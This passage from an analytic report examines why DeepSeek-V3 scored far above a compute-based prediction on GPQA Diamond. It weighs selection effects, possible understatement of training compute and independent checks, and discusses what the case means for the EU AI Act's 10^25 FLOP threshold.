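Suppose the line is exactly right on average for 50 new models. The chance that at least one scores above its 95% prediction interval is 72%. With the scatter of 8.4 points in our main fit, the model that most exceeds its prediction should do so by about 19 points. An analyst who saw only that model would conclude that the fit had failed, even though it had worked as intended for the other 49. The number 50 is only for illustration, but with 20 models the largest gap should still be about 16 points.

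Judged this way, V3's 23 points above the line are only slightly more than the best of a large group would normally achieve. With Epoch AI's newer scores, the scatter is about 6 points, so the best of 50 models should be about 13 points above the line, but V3 was nearly 23 points above it. V3 therefore remains unusual in the better data, where selection explains much less of the gap.

Most of the scatter around the fit comes from real differences between models, so a model selected for its high residual is probably a good one. A smaller part comes from which questions happened to be on the test, and the model with the highest residual was probably also lucky in the questions it got. If this luck has a standard deviation of 3 points, it accounts for 13% of the residual variance in the main fit. About 3 of the 23 points by which V3 beat the prediction should then disappear on a new set of equally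 hard questions. The same calculation with the newer scores gives 6 points.

The other late-2024 models help to separate these explanations. If V3 beat the prediction only because it was the best of a large group, models released around the same time should fall on both sides of the line. The two Qwen2.5 models and Phi-4 are all well above it. We did not choose those three at random either, but their scores suggest that the line was out of date by then.

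### Why the causes don't add up

The separate estimates add up to more than the whole residual. Release date accounts for about 9 points in our own fit, the geometric-mean rule gives 8 for routing, and a fivefold saving from distillation gives 7.5. The total is about 25 points, without counting better pre-training text or luck.

The total is too high because it counts some improvements twice. Scores rose during 2024 because developers adopted better training text, distillation, improved post-training and, in some cases, mixtures of experts. Any rate of progress measured on their finished models already includes those changes. Ho and colleagues tried to avoid some of this double counting by leaving out models known to be distilled, but developers often don't disclose how they trained a model. Including the distilled models lowered their main estimate only from a factor of 6 per year to a factor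 of 5.

The adjustment for DeepSeek's earlier models overlaps with the others in the same way. DeepSeek-V2, which was above the line by September 2024, shared V3's basic architecture and was probably trained on some of the same text, so its lead already includes the benefits of both. Distillation and better text also overlap whenever another model wrote the text.

After the adjustment for date, V3 still scores about 14 points higher than a typical model of December 2024. Routing, training text and distillation can explain this gap only to the extent that DeepSeek used them more, or better, than other developers did at the time.

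## Does the miss cast doubt on the declared compute or on compute thresholds?

DeepSeek-V3's GPQA Diamond score is weak evidence that DeepSeek understated its compute. Understated compute would explain the whole 23-point residual only if the true figure were at least 30 times the declared one, or about three times the compute of Llama 3.1 405B. The score is better evidence against using compute alone to find the most capable models. V3 used about a third of the 10^25 FLOP at which EU law presumes that a model is among the most advanced, yet it outscored all five models in our fit that exceeded that threshold. Below, we use our earlier fits for all conversions between compute and points.

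### Who doubted the figures, and why?

Most of the public doubt came a month after V3's release, when DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 set off a fall in US technology shares. McKenna (2025) collected several skeptics' views in the Fortune article *Everyone is freaking out about Chinese AI startup DeepSeek*. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which US export controls barred it from buying. Elon Musk replied "Obviously" to a clip of the interview. Ted Mortonson, a strategist at the investment firm Baird, doubted that DeepSeek could have built its model with the H800s it had declared. The investor Gavin Baker accepted that a $6 million training run was possible, but only for a company that had already spent hundreds of millions on research.

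None of them estimated how many operations V3's training took. Wang was talking about DeepSeek's total stock of chips, and Baker about costs that DeepSeek had openly left out. Only Mortonson's doubt was about what it takes to train such a model, and he gave no calculation. The article also gives the $6 million as the cost of R1, although DeepSeek had published that figure for V3.

Wang's number may be a garbled version of one from the chip analyst Dylan Patel, who wrote in a November 2024 post that DeepSeek had more than 50,000 "Hopper" GPUs. The technology newsletter Stratechery guessed that this post was the source. Hopper is the chip generation that includes the H100, the H800 and the weaker H20. Patel, Kourabi and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek Debates*, later estimated that DeepSeek had around 50,000 Hopper chips, including about 10,000 H800s and 10,000 H100s. They called the $6 million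 misleading as a total cost, but did not dispute the GPU-hours of the run itself. They were also not surprised that V3 had matched older models with less compute.

Even if DeepSeek had secretly trained V3 on H100s instead of H800s, the operation count would hardly change. Patel and colleagues point out that the two chips have the same computing power.

DeepSeek had a motive to understate its compute, so the suspicion that it did is worth testing. Interconnects warned readers to keep in mind how important the compute story was to the company's reporting.

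### How much could an understatement explain?

If DeepSeek had used five times the declared compute, the 20-model line would predict 41% instead of 34%. That would explain 7.5 points of the 23-point miss. With the slopes from our other fits, it would explain between 4 and 10 points.

The claims about DeepSeek's chip stock allow a more generous test. The declared run used 2,048 chips. The table shows what the fit would predict if DeepSeek had used 20,000 or 50,000 chips for the same length of time, with each chip working as fast as in the declared run. The steepest line is the fit that excludes the three speculative compute figures.

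| Assumption | Multiple of declared compute | Training text needed (trillion tokens) | Prediction, 20-model line | Prediction, steepest line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Declared figures are right | 1 | 14.8 | 34% | 35% |
| Fivefold understatement | 5 | 74 | 41% | 45% |
| 20,000 chips | 10 | 145 | 44% | 49% |
| 50,000 chips | 24 | 360 | 49% | 55% |
| Enough for the steepest line to reach 57% | 35 | 520 | 50% | 57% |
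| Enough for the 20-model line to reach 57% | 140 | 2,100 | 57% | 65% |

Even if DeepSeek had used its entire alleged stock of chips, the main fit would leave 8 points unexplained and the steepest line would leave 2. It is far-fetched that DeepSeek used the entire stock. Patel and colleagues say that it shared the chips with High-Flyer, the hedge fund it grew out of, and that the two used them in several locations for trading, research and serving models as well as training.

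If V3's true compute were three times the declared figure, its score would fall inside the 95% prediction interval of the main fit, though part of the residual would remain unexplained. But adding release dates to the fit also brings the score inside the interval, without assuming any hidden compute. About 14 points of the residual remain after that adjustment, and it would still take a 20-fold understatement of compute to explain them.

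The bigger problem with the inference is that the fit is too loose to check a developer's declared compute. Its prediction interval extends about 18 points either side of the line, which corresponds to a factor of nearly 50 in compute. So a score can't show whether a developer was honest and had good methods or hid two-thirds of its training compute.

The same reasoning would also imply that other developers hid compute. Microsoft's Phi-4 scored 29 points above the line, so Microsoft would have had to use nearly 500 times the compute implied by the model's size and training text. Export controls gave Microsoft no reason to hide compute, and distillation and carefully prepared text are much more likely explanations.

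### Checks that do not use the score

V3's published weights show how many parameters it uses per token, so DeepSeek could not have hidden compute by understating that number. Any large amount of hidden compute must have come from more training text, repeated passes over the same text, or undeclared stages of training. If training used five times the declared compute, it would have processed 74 trillion tokens, four times what Alibaba reported for Qwen2.5.

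The declared GPU-hours are also consistent with the other details DeepSeek published. Stratechery compared the computation required with the capacity of the 2,048 chips. It assumed 333 billion operations per token, a third more than DeepSeek's engineers later reported. At full 8-bit speed, the chips could have done this in about 0.7 million GPU-hours. DeepSeek declared four times as many, which is ample even with ordinary inefficiency.

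Another check uses the batch size, the amount of text a model processes in each training step before its parameters are adjusted. V3's batches grew to 15,360 sequences during pre-training. At 4,096 tokens per sequence and 19.9 seconds per step, the cluster would process 273 billion tokens a day, close to the 272.8 billion that DeepSeek's engineers reported.

These checks show that the figures are consistent with one another, but DeepSeek supplied nearly all of them. Outside measurements would be better evidence. MLPerf, an industry contest for training speed, now includes a test based on V3. MLCommons (2026), the group that runs MLPerf, describes the test as a small part of pre-training. Participants start from a lightly adapted copy of DeepSeek's finished weights and train on public web text until the loss falls to 3.6.

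The cloud company CoreWeave says it finished the test in 2.02 minutes on 8,192 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell Ultra chips. That is about 276 GPU-hours, or a ten-thousandth of V3's declared total. The hardware maker ASUS also reports a result in MLCommons' *Supplemental Results Discussion for MLPerf Training v6.0* (2026).

These results show that other organizations can train a model with V3's architecture at large scale. They don't verify DeepSeek's speed on H800s, because the chips are different and the published times don't give tokens processed per second. They also can't show that 14.8 trillion tokens were enough to produce V3's scores, since every participant starts with a model DeepSeek already trained.

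### What the EU threshold does

The EU's AI Act puts extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". They must test the model, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and secure the model against cyberattacks. A model falls in this category if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has them. The company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that level or learning that it will.

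The presumption can be wrong in either direction. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) allow a company above the threshold to argue that its model is less capable than presumed, using benchmark results or forecasts based on scaling analyses as evidence. Our fit is a simple example of such an analysis, and its 36-point interval is so wide that a forecast from compute alone would prove little.

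The Commission can decide that the extra duties apply to a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. It can also change the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve.

These duties took effect in August 2025, and companies with models already on the market have until August 2027 to comply. They did not apply to V3 at its release, but V3 is still a useful test of how well the threshold works.

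### How the rules would count V3

The guidelines count every operation performed in training equally, whatever its precision, so DeepSeek's 8-bit operations count in full. A company can calculate the total from its hardware use or from the model's design, using any method it believes is accurate to within 30%.

The guidelines also give the standard formula, which uses the total number of parameters, but they give it only for "some dense" language models and don't mention mixture-of-experts models. A count of the operations performed still has to use V3's active parameters. V3's 3.3 to 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP is well below the threshold, even with a 30% error. Someone who wrongly put all 671 billion parameters into the formula would get 6.0 × 10^25 FLOP and conclude that V3 used six times the threshold.

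Some of the compute DeepSeek left out of its total would count under the EU's rules. The Commission includes the compute for generating private synthetic text, even text the developer discards, but not exploratory experiments or the training of a teacher model. For synthetic text alone to raise V3's total to 10^25 FLOP, DeepSeek would have had to generate about 8 trillion tokens with a dense model the size of Llama 3.1 405B, more than half the amount of text used to train V3.

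Under the guidelines, further training by the same company also counts toward the original model's total. R1 started from V3's base model, so the two would count as one model. Adding Epoch AI's estimate for R1-Zero brings the total to only about 3.9 × 10^24 FLOP.

### The case against compute thresholds

V3 is a clear example of a model that a compute threshold misses. In Epoch AI's older table, the five models above 10^25 FLOP averaged 39% on GPQA Diamond, and the 15 below it averaged 31%. That 8-point gap is no larger than the typical scatter around our line. V3 scored 57%, 6 points more than the best of the five and at least 15 more than the other four.

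A capable model below the threshold can also go unnoticed for a while. For now, the guidelines base the duty to notify on compute alone, so a company with a model like V3 would not have to report it. The Commission would have to find out about the model's abilities some other way.

Excluding the teacher model's compute leaves another gap, because distillation can make a model much more capable while adding little to its official total. Including it would also be a problem, because a developer may not know how much compute went into someone else's model.

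Sanderson and colleagues argue more broadly against relying on controlling hardware. They trained small language models at two sizes and tested techniques that help at any scale. Together, these techniques achieved the same performance with up to 3.5 times less compute. If a saving that large applied to a model that needed 10^25 FLOP, a developer could match it with 2.9 × 10^24, less than V3 used. Most developers had already adopted these techniques by 2024, so the experiment illustrates the argument but does not explain V3's advantage. The researchers conclude that governments also need to follow research on algorithms.

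Their main target is export controls, which are supposed to slow developers down. A reporting threshold only has to identify models that deserve a closer look. V3's success is therefore a bigger problem for someone who expects chip restrictions to prevent capable models than for someone who uses compute to decide which models to test.

### The case for a first filter

Compute's main advantage is that a company can estimate it before training starts. Benchmark scores don't exist until there is a model to test, and by then a regulator may have little time to act. Compute also combines model size and the amount of training text in a single number that companies can calculate fairly easily. The Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" when explaining its lower threshold of 10^23 FLOP for identifying general-purpose models. It considers a compute threshold the most suitable approach for now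 and says it may use benchmarks later.

This defense works only if the Commission updates the threshold and looks for capable models below it. Lowering the threshold to 3 × 10^24 FLOP would have covered V3. It would also have added four older models to the five already above the threshold in Epoch AI's table, and those four scored only 37% to 45%. Counting all parameters instead would have covered V3, DeepSeek-V2 and DeepSeek-Coder-V2, but the result would no longer measure compute.

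It is also unclear which way the threshold should move. If it is meant to cover every model above a fixed level of ability, it has to fall as methods improve. At the commonly cited rate of progress, the compute needed to reach a given level falls threefold each year, so the threshold would have to drop from 10^25 to about V3's compute within a year. But the guidelines say that "high-impact capabilities" does not refer to a fixed level and will change as the most advanced models improve. If those models also use more and more compute, a threshold meant to cover only them might have to rise.

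V3 scored about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet on GPQA Diamond, but 13 points below OpenAI's o1-preview, which had come out three months earlier. Whether V3 was among the "most advanced" models of December 2024 therefore depends on whether the comparison includes reasoning models, which can't be determined from V3's compute.

### What could an observer have said in December 2024?

For a new language model known only to have used 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, our simple line would have predicted a GPQA Diamond score of 34%, and the fit with release dates would have predicted 43%. Both have wide prediction intervals, so a responsible forecast would have been around 35% to 45%, with anything from about 20% to 60% possible.

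The observer should also have warned that the score was more likely to fall above the simple line than below it. The older models' age and formatting errors had lowered the line, the line was fitted without the best closed models, and the new model might have learned from a stronger one.

The choice of fit matters most for predicting whether a model will reach a particular score. If the errors follow a bell curve, the simple line gives a 4% chance of scoring at least 50%, while the fit with release dates gives about 20%. A regulator who had seen only the 4% estimate might reasonably have decided not to test the model.
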